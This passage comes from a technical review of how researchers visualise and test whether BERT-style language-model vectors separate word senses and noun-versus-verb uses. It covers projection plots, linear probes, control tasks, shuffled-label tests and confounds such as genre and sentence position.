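| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
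| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

They take this as support for a smaller subspace that holds word senses, and conjecture that grammar has a separate one. The first claim is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random choice of 128 dimensions lowers the score by little more than one point. Information about senses is therefore spread widely enough to survive almost any projection of that size. The trained matrix has a clear advantage only at 32 dimensions or fewer. The evidence for a separate grammatical subspace is that another matrix, trained on the tree structure of sentences, points in largely different directions. That matrix was not trained on parts of speech, so we can't tell from this comparison where the difference between nouns and verbs lies.

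Coenen and colleagues also took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that used one word in two senses, such as "He thereupon went to London" and "He went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". In the last layer, the word's vector was closer to the centroid of the wrong sense 2.43 per cent of the time in single sentences and 8.23 per cent of the time in joined ones. Adding a random sentence made no difference, so the other use of the word caused the increase. Both error rates would probably be higher on new text, because each centroid included the sentence being tested. A sentence that uses a word in two ways, such as "they walk to work, and it is a long walk", could put both points closer to the middle of the plot, so it is safer to leave such sentences out when collecting sentences for one.

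### "Values", "bank", "bark" and "shade"

Gimpel's *Visualizing BERT*, a page of teaching material, plots the word "values" as both a noun and a verb. Gimpel took 15,000 occurrences of the word from Wikipedia and old books on Project Gutenberg, and ran t-SNE on their vectors from the last layer of a large BERT. The verbs form a group in the lower left corner. Most of the rest are nouns, with those meaning principles or standards on the left and those meaning scientific or mathematical values on the right.

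Yet the most distinct group, at the top, consists of the phrase "production values". A fixed phrase can be at least as distinct as a grammatical category. The plot also shows only 750 of the 15,000 points, so some of the empty space between groups may contain occurrences that Gimpel didn't draw.

*Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (Wiedemann et al., 2019) uses t-SNE to compare how three models represent "bank". Points for different senses are mostly mixed in Flair and ELMo, two older designs that read text in each direction separately, though ELMo's main senses are somewhat further apart. Only BERT produces some clearly separate groups. All three models use context, so context alone doesn't guarantee such groups. The comparison shows nothing about parts of speech, because every word in the dataset behind the plot has only one, and "bank" is always a noun.

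The paper's sense-labelling test gave each occurrence of a word the sense of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. For one use of the verb "watch", the neighbour had a slightly different sense but was also a verb. Wiedemann and colleagues comment that the method can tell word classes apart "even though BERT never learned POS classes explicitly" (POS stands for part of speech). They also give a counterexample, in which the nearest neighbour of the verb "balloon" in "taken to balloon in a heady way" was a noun, from a sentence about a balloon going up.

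Their scores give a rough idea of how often this happens. When they limited the candidates to senses of the correct part of speech, scores on the two test sets where words vary in part of speech rose by 1.6 to 6.8 points, depending on the test set and the labelled collection. The original method must therefore have picked neighbours with the wrong part of speech for at least a few per cent of the words in most of these tests. So nearest neighbours in BERT usually share a part of speech, but with a noticeable number of exceptions.

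*Shades of meaning* (Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) plots "bark" and "shade" and, unusually, colours each point by the word's Italian translation. For each word, Cevoli and colleagues took 500 passages of about 100 words from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and translated them into Italian with Google Translate. Italian has different words for the bark of a tree ("corteccia") and the bark of a dog ("abbaio" or "latrato"), so the translation distinguishes the two meanings. "Shade" had 16 translations, which they merged into 14 meanings. They relied on the translations because these agreed well enough with the choices of three English speakers who labelled the same passages.

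In the t-SNE plot, the two meanings of "bark" are largely separate, while those of "shade" overlap. A second version of the plot adds lines between points that are near neighbours in the full vector space. Very few of these lines connect the two meanings of "bark", but many connect those of "shade". Adding such lines is a good way to make a t-SNE plot more trustworthy, because readers can see where the layout has separated true neighbours.

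Cevoli and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on half of the vectors and tested it on the other half. It identified the meaning of "bark" correctly 94 per cent of the time and that of "shade" 74 per cent of the time. With labels chosen by at least two of the three people, the figures were 98 and 84 per cent. The average cosine similarity was 0.57 for two uses with the same meaning and 0.49 for two with different meanings, a much smaller difference than the plot of "bark" suggests.

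The colours mark meaning, so the verb in "dogs bark" and the noun in "a loud bark" can have the same colour. If Cevoli and colleagues had also coloured the dog group by part of speech, the plot could have shown whether BERT separates a noun from a verb when their meanings are closely related.

### Do the groups match dictionary senses?

Dictionary writers have to decide how many senses a word has, and a plot with clear groups might help them. *Probing visualizations of neural word embeddings for lexicographic use* (Tóth and Abdelzaher, eLex 2023) tested this idea on four words. For each word, they combined the example sentences from the online Oxford Learner's Dictionaries with 1,000 corpus sentences, and took the vectors from the last layer of the large BERT model.

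They then ran k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups, and used the silhouette score to find the best number. They did this in the full 1,024 dimensions and again after projecting the vectors with each of four methods, including t-SNE.

| Word | Dictionary senses | Best number of groups, full space | Best number of groups, t-SNE | Silhouette, full space | Silhouette, t-SNE |
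|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0.113 | 0.563 |
| mouth | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.112 | 0.481 |
| risk | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| sound | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0.107 | 0.591 |

The groups did not match the dictionary senses for any of the four words, even when there were exactly as many groups as senses. In the full space, one of the two groups of "mouth" contained every dictionary sense, and the other came mostly from romantic fiction. BERT had distinguished a genre that the dictionary's examples don't cover, which may interest a lexicographer but is not a separate sense of the word.

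Parts of speech were separated more clearly. For "sound", t-SNE and two of the other methods placed nouns, verbs and adjectives in different areas. For "risk", the verbs shared a group with some nouns in the full space, while t-SNE gave a group in which the dictionary's examples were all verbs. But when k-means divided the t-SNE plot of "sound" into four groups, it put the verb meaning "give an impression" with the noun meaning "impression", and the verb for making a noise with the corresponding noun. Nouns and verbs were visibly apart within these groups, but related meanings were close enough for the algorithm to combine them.

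Tóth and Abdelzaher consider the higher silhouette scores after projection an improvement, and note that the sentences within each group also had more in common. The second observation is the better argument, since a projection that preserves neighbours can help a person find similar sentences. The scores alone are poor evidence because t-SNE can make weakly separated groups look compact. The study shows the same problem with another method, spectral embedding, which builds its plot from a graph of similarities. Changing how it measures similarity raised the silhouette score for "mouth" from 0.577 to 0.775, but the groups became more mixed in meaning.

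### How researchers chose the pictures

Loureiro and colleagues are unusually open about how they chose their plots. They show "square" with UMAP and "spring" with PCA because, for each word, they used whichever of the two methods gave "the most interpretable visualization". They say either method would have led to similar observations, but they show only one plot of each word. Both words come from a set of 20 nouns that two experts picked from a few hundred candidates, partly for how easy their senses were to interpret. The experts also removed senses that people would find hard to tell apart.

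If someone picks "walk" because its plot looks good, the plot may still be right about "walk", but it doesn't show how many other words behave the same way. Picking the method or its settings for the same reason also weakens the conclusion about "walk" itself.

Suppose that a plot shows a clean gap 80 per cent of the time when the model really separates a word's uses, and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. With a method fixed in advance, a clean plot is four times as likely in the first case. Now suppose that a researcher tries two methods, whose results are independent, and publishes the cleaner plot. The chance of having a clean plot to publish is

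$$1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96 \quad \text{or} \quad 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

so it is only 2.7 times as likely when the separation is real. With five independent attempts, the ratio falls to about 1.5. Real methods run on the same vectors tend to agree, which makes the loss smaller than this, but readers can't estimate it unless they know how many plots the researcher tried.

The choice of PCA casts only limited doubt on Loureiro and colleagues' results, because any gap in the PCA plot of "spring" also exists in the full space. They also tested the nearest-centroid method on held-out sentences. With the large BERT, it correctly classified 97.8 per cent of the uses of "spring" and 96.1 per cent of those of "square". These results don't depend on a plot, but they apply to nouns with clearly different meanings. Loureiro and colleagues left out ambiguity between nouns and verbs on the grounds that part-of-speech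 taggers already handle it well.

The best projection method varies from word to word. In *LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025), a computational linguist compared PCA with a version of UMAP on BERT's vectors. For "strike", UMAP gave three groups that mostly matched the full space, while PCA often put nearest neighbours in different groups. For "cell", PCA separated biological cells from prison cells more clearly than UMAP did. For "post", UMAP's groups were inconsistent with the nearest neighbours in the full space. A researcher who chose plots by appearance might pick the better method for "strike" and "cell" but publish a misleading plot of "post", and nobody could tell from the plots alone which one was wrong.

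A check against the full vector space did confirm their plot of "active". In BERT's middle layers, uses before a noun ("the northernmost active volcano") separated from uses after a linking verb ("the volcano is still active"). The word is an adjective in both positions, so here BERT's vectors reflect a grammatical distinction finer than part of speech.

Tóth and Abdelzaher also adjusted their settings by hand, guided by the silhouette scores and by how sensible the groups looked. For "sound", they report the scores for nine combinations of t-SNE settings. The scores all fall between 0.546 and 0.591 and all suggest four groups, so it is unlikely that one lucky setting produced the result.

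*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) instead uses a fixed rule to choose which layer to plot. Its PCA and t-SNE plots show true and false answers in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, each at the layer where the distance between the averages of the two classes is largest relative to the spread within them. This rule still favours separation, because it uses the labels, but the paper applies it to every model and dataset, so readers also see several cases where the points overlap heavily.

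### Current left-to-right models

Almost all the plots of single words described above come from versions of BERT. Scatter plots of a single homograph from current left-to-right models, such as Llama or Qwen, appear to be very rare, even though anyone with access to the weights could make one. Scott and colleagues studied ambiguous words in both families in 2026, but they reported distances between pairs of uses rather than scatter plots.

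The closest recent example may be *ICA Lens* (2026), which follows four occurrences of "bank" through the layers of several models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. It breaks each vector into components with labels such as "Bank, Mortgage" instead of plotting it as a point. The four occurrences start with the same components and acquire different ones as the layers add context. All four are nouns, and they appear in the same paragraph, so the context of each later occurrence includes the earlier ones.

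Other recent plots differ in the model or in what they show. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) uses UMAP on three older left-to-right models, but colours the points by the model's confidence in its next-word prediction. *ViConBERT* (2025) plots the Vietnamese word "khoan", which can mean drilling, a drill or "stop". Its model was trained to distinguish senses, so the separate groups in the plot are not evidence about a frozen model.

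*Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026) contains a large t-SNE plot of nouns and verbs, made from 14,000 occurrences of 70 English homophones, words that sound like another word. Nouns tend to appear on one side and verbs on the other. But many homophones differ in spelling, as "sea" and "see" do, and each word forms its own group in the plot. The pattern could therefore arise because some words are usually nouns and others are usually verbs, an explanation that a plot of "walk" alone rules out.

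The BERT plots can't fill this gap because BERT, unlike Llama or Qwen, also uses the words after "walk".

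## Is the separation there in the full space?

Four calculations on the original vectors can test whether the noun and verb uses of "walk" are separated. From least to most sensitive, they are the silhouette score, the agreement among nearest neighbours, the distance between the two category means relative to the spread around them, and the accuracy of a linear probe on sentences it was not trained on. All four need noun and verb labels that somebody assigned before looking at a plot.

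### Silhouette score

For each occurrence, let $a_i$ be its average distance from the other occurrences in its own category, and $b_i$ its average distance from those in the other category. Its silhouette score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the score of the sample is the average over all occurrences. Suppose two nouns lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and two verbs at 5 and 7. The noun at 0 is 2 units from the other noun and 6 from the average verb, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. The noun at 2 scores (4 − 2)/4, or 0.5. The verbs mirror the nouns, and the sample scores 0.58.

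The groups in the formula should be the nouns and the verbs. Tóth and Abdelzaher's scores of about 0.11 in BERT's full space were instead for groups found by k-means. K-means makes its groups compact by design, so they tend to score above 0 even when the data has no real clusters. If verbs are rare, reporting the average for each category also helps, because the nouns will dominate the overall score.

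A high silhouette score is good evidence of separation, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a low score is weak evidence against it. Suppose the uses in each category scatter evenly in all 768 directions around their mean, with a total variance of 100, and the two means are 5 units apart. The average squared distance is 200 within a category and 225 between categories. Typical distances are therefore about 14.1 and 15, which gives a silhouette score of only 0.06. But the standard deviation in any single direction is $\sqrt{100/768}$, or about 0.36, so a boundary halfway between the means is almost seven standard deviations from each and separates the categories almost perfectly.

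### Nearest neighbours

For each occurrence, the neighbour test finds the ten others closest to it in the full space and counts how many share its category. The test depends only on the order of the distances, so it works despite the small difference between 14.1 and 15. In the example above, with 100 nouns and 100 verbs, nearly all of the ten neighbours would share the occurrence's category.

The count of neighbours in the same category is only informative when compared with chance. In a sample of 180 nouns and 20 verbs, a noun's neighbours would be nouns 90 per cent of the time if category made no difference, and a verb's neighbours would be verbs less than 10 per cent of the time. Overall agreement could therefore be 85 per cent even if most verbs' neighbours were nouns.

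Repeated phrases can inflate the result. If "went for a walk" occurs 30 times, those occurrences may be one another's nearest neighbours, so near-duplicates should be removed from the sample first. The test can also miss a real difference between nouns and verbs when a larger difference, such as topic, determines which points are close. For example, a noun use of "walk" in a sentence about dogs may lie nearest to verb uses in other sentences about dogs.

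### Distance between the means

A comparison of means looks along one direction only. Let $m_N$ and $m_V$ be the average noun and verb vectors, and $u$ the direction from one to the other, with length 1. After projecting every use onto $u$, we can divide the distance between the means by the standard deviation within the categories:

$$r = \frac{\lVert m_V - m_N \rVert}{\sigma_u}$$

If the uses in each category follow a bell curve along this line, with equal spread, 16 per cent of them fall on the wrong side of the midpoint at a ratio of 2, and about 2 per cent at a ratio of 4. Averaging many uses cancels much of the topic variation that causes errors in the neighbour test.

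The ratio fails if a category has more than one centre. If half of the nouns lie on one side of the verbs and half on the other, the noun and verb means could coincide even though every noun's neighbours are nouns.

### A probe on held-out sentences

A linear probe can use any direction, including one in which the class means are close together but the spread within each class is even smaller. It would therefore find the category that PCA missed in the toy example, where the category accounted for only 2 per cent of the variance.

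The usual procedure is five-fold cross-validation, which divides the uses into five parts, trains a probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. Houghton and colleagues did this separately for each word, and drew equal numbers of noun and verb uses so that guessing would score 0.50. Uses from the same document should go into the same part, or the probe may score well by detecting which document a use came from. If the vectors are standardised, the means and standard deviations should come from the training uses alone.

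A poor probe score is weaker evidence against separation than a good score is for it. With 768 weights to set and perhaps 30 training sentences, a probe can easily miss a direction that separates nouns from verbs. A flat boundary also can't separate nouns that lie on both sides of the verbs, which is a reason to run the neighbour test as well.

### Why a fitted axis misleads

The separation has to be tested on held-out sentences. If all the uses are plotted along the probe's axis, nouns and verbs will almost always form two clean groups, but so would uses with meaningless labels.

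Take 40 uses of "walk" and toss a coin to label each one $-1$ or $+1$. A probe has 768 weights $w$ and an offset $b$, so making it reproduce every label exactly means solving 40 equations in 769 unknowns:

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 40$$

These equations have a solution unless the points have a special arrangement, such as three on one line, and they are the source of the 769-point limit. On a plot along $w$, all the uses labelled $-1$ fall on one spot and all those labelled $+1$ on another. Even with 1,538 points in general position, a flat boundary can separate the two labels for half of all possible labellings.

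An axis drawn through the category means has no weights to train, but it misleads in a similar way. If the labels are random and the total variance is $V$, the expected squared distance between the two means is

$$V\left(\frac{1}{n_N} + \frac{1}{n_V}\right)$$

With $V = 100$ and 20 uses in each group, the expected squared distance between the means is 10, so they are about 3.2 units apart by chance alone. If the variance is equal in all directions, the standard deviation along any one of them is about 0.36, so the random groups appear almost nine standard deviations apart. Real vectors vary more in some directions than in others, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

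A plot along either kind of axis should therefore show only held-out points, which will overlap if the labels are random. Mossing's plot of "pack" along a trained axis showed only held-out points.

### Could the result be luck?

Suppose a probe classifies 16 of 20 held-out uses correctly, and the sample has equal numbers of nouns and verbs. The probability of getting at least 16 right by guessing is

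$$\frac{\binom{20}{16} + \binom{20}{17} + \binom{20}{18} + \binom{20}{19} + \binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{6{,}196}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.006$$

So luck is an unlikely explanation, but the accuracy is only a rough estimate because it is based on 20 uses. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent.

The calculation depends on how the uses are divided between parts of speech. If three-quarters of them are nouns, a program that always answers "noun" has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least 16 of 20 right. The calculation also assumes that the 20 answers are independent, which isn't quite true in cross-validation, because the probes share most of their training data.

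Shuffling avoids both problems. It leaves the vectors of "walk" unchanged, randomly reassigns the same noun and verb labels among them, and repeats the whole procedure, including the training. If $k$ of 999 shuffles do at least as well as the true labels, the probability of such a result by chance is $(k+1)/1{,}000$. Because all the uses are of one word and the numbers of nouns and verbs stay the same, neither word identity nor the balance of the sample can explain a better score with the true labels. When Houghton and colleagues shuffled labels within each word, average accuracy was 0.50 to 0.51, compared with up to 0.94 for the true labels.

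Testing many layers or words makes a lucky result more likely. With 13 independent layers, there would be a 49 per cent chance that at least one passed the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 13 layers the threshold becomes 0.0038, so 16 correct answers out of 20 are no longer enough and 17 are needed. Searching 78 words in 13 layers takes 1,014 tests and would require 19 correct answers.

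That is too strict for layers, because neighbouring ones give similar results. A better method is to search all the layers again in each of the 999 shuffles, record the best accuracy each time, and compare the best accuracy under the true labels with those 999 values. Alternatively, a researcher can choose the word and the layer on one set of sentences and run a single test on another.

Labels can also be shuffled in a way that holds some other property fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on states from different positions in a model's written reasoning. To rule out that the probes detect only position, it shuffles labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still did better in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC about 0.28 higher on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher on Qwen 2.5 7B. For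 "walk", one could shuffle labels only among uses at a similar place in the sentence. If verbs tend to come earlier, the shuffled labels keep that tendency, so a probe's score is evidence of more than position only if it is higher than the score with shuffled labels.

### Control tasks

Shuffling tags within one word is similar to the control task, in which a second probe learns one random tag for each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) drew the random tags in proportion to how common the real ones are. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

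They trained the probes on nearly 40,000 sentences, using vectors from the first contextual layer of ELMo. The table gives accuracies in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
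| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes predict real tags almost equally well, but the large non-linear probe predicts nonsense tags nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is therefore poor evidence that the vectors are organised by part of speech. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. Probes on ELMo's second contextual layer were less accurate than probes on the first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer might simply have easier access to the word's identity.

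Their control can't work for "walk" alone, because it would give every occurrence the same random tag, which any probe will predict perfectly. A control for a single word can instead shuffle the labels of its individual occurrences.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues attacked the reasoning behind control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ the tag of a word in it, and $I$ mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The paper's claim that the vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence has a short proof. Processing can never add information, and if different sentences always give different vectors, some function could turn the vectors back into the sentence, so

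$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I\big(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S)$$

The quantities at the two ends are equal, so those between them are equal too. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the vectors encode the tag or the probe has learned it, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build. The paper also objects that random tags don't resemble language. A control task gives "love" the same tag every time, either noun or verb, so the best possible strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag, and memorising words is part of knowing a language.

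Its experiments compared multilingual BERT with fastText, an older method that ignores context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. Knowing the fastText vector cut it to 0.39 bits, and knowing BERT's cut it to 0.23. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages and worse in several others. In theory it cannot do worse, and the paper attributes these results to limited training data. The small gains are a good argument against using ordinary tagging to study context, since most words are unambiguous. They are much less informative about a sample made up entirely of "walk", where a method that ignores context can do no better than guess the more common category.

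The proof requires every vector to be unique to its sentence. In a left-to-right model, "Walk" has the same vector in "Walk the dog" and "Walk times vary", so the vector contains less information about the word's part of speech than the sentence does. The theorem holds for BERT, but it concerns what an unlimited decoder could recover.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of an encrypted document, which in theory contains as much information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key can't use it. They therefore measure usable information, meaning what a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. To isolate what context adds, they train one probe on the layer-0 vector alone and another on that vector joined to the contextual one, then take the difference between their results.

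Giving the probes the layer-0 vector as well largely settled the question about ELMo's layers. The first contextual layer had seemed to offer 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information beyond layer 0, and the second only 0.16. When the probes also had the layer-0 vector, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, too, part-of-speech information missing from layer 0 lasted into deeper layers than the simple comparison suggested. Within a sample of "walk", layer 0 differs only by position, so an ordinary probe already measures mostly what context adds.

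Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the tags are to extract by calculating how many bits it would take to send them all to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a large probe scored 97.5 per cent on real tags and 91.9 on random ones, but the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. One version of the method trains the probe on growing portions of the data, and the total is smaller if the probe predicts well early on. A simple way to apply the idea is to plot a learning curve for "walk". If ten labelled uses are enough to classify the rest, the difference between its noun and verb uses is easy to extract.

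Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between encoding and learning directly. A probe's average penalty is

$$H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

where $R$ is the vector and the last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. The penalty can be low because the vector is informative or because the probe fits well, and these are different reasons. They also argue that control tasks and the objectors' own baseline make equivalent errors. Their experiments support this less well than they say. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the two criteria "highly agree", yet the rank correlations are only 0.09 to 0.16. That is about as high as the correlation between two versions of the same criterion, but it is weak.

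Two of the objectors, Pimentel and Cotterell, later revised the theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), which defines information for a learner with limited data. Processing a sentence can help such a learner, though extra dimensions can also hurt. With very few examples, the learner predicted tags less well from BERT's vectors than from the tags' overall frequencies alone. A probe on a few dozen uses of "walk" may therefore fail only because the sample is small.

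### Controls in recent studies

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) still use selectivity in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They define decodability as the held-out score minus the control score, and measure it for part of speech and 11 other properties in two Pythia models. They also measured how sensitive the models' predictions were to changes along the probe's directions. When they cut the training data to as little as 1/64, the uncorrected sensitivity rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its full-data peak. After they subtracted the control task's value, the peak stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times the original.

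A probe can have low selectivity even when the information is present. In the Chinese results of *Model Internal Sleuthing*, linear probes for inflection on Qwen2.5-1.5B have a selectivity of 0.12 at the input and 0.44 at the last layer, while probes for the dictionary word stay at almost exactly 0. This is probably because identifying the dictionary word, like the control task, means learning one label per word, so the two tasks are equally easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a related problem. Its probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

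Some studies prevent memorisation through their choice of data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't apply to its probes, because no word appears in both the training and test sets and the probe is a single linear layer. Restricting the sample to one word has a similar effect, since there is only one word to memorise.

A probe with good average accuracy on held-out text can still fail on particular kinds of sentences. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes for grammatical links between words on natural text and tested them on constructed sentences. Putting a few adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 0.4. A probe for "walk" should also be tested on sentences in which the word that shows whether it is a noun or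 a verb is several places away.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) predict the vectors from known features, the reverse of what a probe does. If the prediction gets worse when part of speech is removed, the category contributes something that the remaining features don't. In their tests, grammatical and lexical features contributed independently. For "walk", the features could include its position in the sentence and the topic, which a held-out probe might use without anyone noticing.

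### Pairing each plot with its numbers

Before making any plot, researchers should remove near-duplicate sentences, label the uses, set aside about a third of the documents for testing, and write down which layers and settings they will try. They should then print the numerical results next to the plot.

| Plot | What to report with it |
|---|---|
| PCA | Share of variance shown, held-out probe accuracy for nouns and for verbs, and how many pairs of components were inspected |
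| t-SNE or UMAP | Silhouette score in the full space, share of same-category neighbours for nouns and for verbs with chance levels, settings, and number of runs |
| Axis through the category means | Held-out points only, with the distance between their means divided by their spread |
| Axis of a probe | Held-out points only, with the number correct (such as 16 of 20) and the result of shuffling |
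| Best layer or best word | Results for every layer and word tried, and a shuffling test that repeats the search |

Measurements in the full space will sometimes conflict with the plot. If a PCA plot shows an overlap but the probe classifies 95 of 100 held-out uses correctly, the categories differ in dimensions that the plot leaves out. If t-SNE shows a wide gap, nearest neighbours in the full space usually share a category, and the silhouette score is 0.05, the categories do separate, but the width of the gap is an artefact. If a PCA plot shows a clean gap but the probe performs at chance on new sentences, the most likely explanations are that the sample was small or that someone tried many plots and chose the best-looking one.

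## Is it grammatical category that separates the points?

A separation between the noun and verb uses of "walk" can pass every test in the full space and still be caused by something other than grammar. Suppose a sample contains 100 nouns, 80 from guidebooks and 20 from novels, and 100 verbs, 20 from guidebooks and 80 from novels. A probe that detects only genre will label about 80 per cent of held-out uses correctly. Shuffling the labels won't reveal that the probe relies on genre, because it also breaks the link between label and genre, so a probe trained on the true labels will still score much higher.

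Noun and verb uses also tend to differ in meaning, neighboring words, position in the sentence and topic. Any one of these differences could produce two groups on its own.

### Differences in meaning

Li, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Word class flexibility*, used PCA to plot BERT's vectors for "ring" and "work", each of which can be a noun or a verb. The noun and verb uses of "ring" hardly overlapped, while those of "work" overlapped heavily. Category alone can't explain this difference, because both words change category. They differ in meaning, since the noun "ring" is usually a band for the finger and the verb usually means to make a sound, while the noun and verb "work" are close in meaning. The plots pooled all the inflected forms of each word, so spelling could have helped to separate "ringing" from the noun "ring", but it could have done the same for "working" and the noun "work".

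They also had five people rate each of 138 words from 0 to 2 for how similar its noun and verb meanings were. Forty words, including "walk", scored 2.0, and 13, including "ring", "bear" and "train", scored 0. The more similar people rated the meanings, the more similar BERT's average noun and verb vectors tended to be, and this relationship strengthened with each layer up to about the fourth. A gap between the noun and verb points for "ring" could therefore reflect meaning rather than grammar, so "walk" is a much better test word.

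Meaning can also separate uses that share a part of speech. In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) compared only senses with the same part of speech, because they expected BERT to distinguish parts of speech easily. Students arranged the senses of 32 words on a screen, placing related senses close together. Their distances had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the distances between BERT's average vectors for the senses. Unrelated senses, such as the two kinds of "bat", were further apart in BERT than related ones, such as "chicken" the animal and "chicken" the meat. A classifier also confused unrelated senses far less often, with an F score of 0.992 against 0.752 for related ones.

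In *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) got a weaker result from more tightly controlled sentences. For each of 112 words, they wrote four sentences that usually differed in a single word, such as "He saw a furry bat" and "He saw a wooden bat". BERT and ELMo placed uses with the same meaning closer together, but neither model clearly placed unrelated meanings further apart than related ones. People did distinguish the two, giving unrelated meanings a median relatedness rating of 0 and related ones a median of 2, on a scale from 0 to 4. The results may differ because Nair and colleagues used natural text, where unrelated meanings also come with different topics and neighbouring words. If so, some of the apparent distance between meanings comes from differences in context.

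### Adjacent words

Contextual vectors contain a good deal of information about the surrounding words. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested BERT, ELMo and GPT for several kinds of this information and recovered all of them, often almost perfectly. In *ICA Lens*, the components of "bank" in an early layer of GPT-2 Small include one labelled "Early noun" and another labelled "Follows 'the'". If most nouns in a sample follow "a" or "the" and most verbs follow "to" or "they", a little information about the previous word is enough to produce two groups.

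Specially written sentences can rule out the adjacent words as the cause. "Walk" is a noun in "They planned her walk home" and a verb in "They made her walk home", but it has the same position, the same adjacent words and nearly the same meaning in both. The main verb now determines the category, so the set needs many verbs of each kind ("mapped", "praised" and "discussed" for the noun, "let", "helped" and "had" for the verb). A probe should then be tested on sentences whose main verbs were not in its training data.

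No design can remove every difference in context, because identical contexts would give identical vectors. At best, it can ensure that no single word or position is enough to identify the category.

Houghton and colleagues tried instead to subtract the effect of context from the part of the vector specific to one word in one category. Because their models were left-to-right, they only had to account for earlier words. They trained a linear map on other words to predict a word's vector from the vector just before it, then applied the map to the words under study. In the deepest layer, the map accounted for only 11 to 21 per cent of the word-specific part, depending on the model. A non-linear map did no better.

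This is decent evidence that the word-specific part is more than a general trace of what came before. But the control doesn't cover the difference that separates all nouns from all verbs. It would also miss a layer that responds differently to "the" when the next word is "walk".

### Position, genre and topic

A word's position in the sentence can alone determine how BERT's vectors are arranged, as the spiral for "happy" showed. English verbs often follow a short subject, so they are the second or third word, while nouns used as objects come later. Noun and verb uses might therefore separate because of position rather than grammatical category. Researchers can control for this in natural text by pairing each noun use with a verb use at the same position and discarding the rest.

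The same approach works for genre. In the sample of guidebooks and novels, keeping 20 nouns and 20 verbs from each source lowers the accuracy of a probe that detects only genre to 50 per cent, but it also discards 120 of the 200 uses. Balancing several properties at once quickly becomes impractical, since four bands of position, three genres and five topics make 60 combinations, each needing both nouns and verbs.

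After balancing, PCA may still separate the points by genre, with guidebooks on one side and novels on the other, but each side will contain equal numbers of nouns and verbs, so readers shouldn't mistake the gap for a grammatical one.

### A crossed design with "bark"

Researchers who study nouns and verbs in the brain have a similar problem, because most verbs describe actions and most nouns name objects. In *Nouns, verbs, objects, actions, and abstractions*, Moseley and Pulvermüller (2014) addressed it by varying category and meaning independently. Eighteen people read concrete nouns ("mouse"), concrete verbs ("peel"), abstract nouns ("clue") and abstract verbs ("bide") in a scanner. Brain activity differed between the concrete nouns and verbs but not between the abstract ones, which suggests that meaning caused the difference. *Neural Representation of Chinese Word Classes*, a meta-analysis,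 cites an earlier study in which responses to action-related nouns were more like those to action verbs than those to nouns with visual associations. Neither result is evidence about language models, but the same crossed design can be used to study them.

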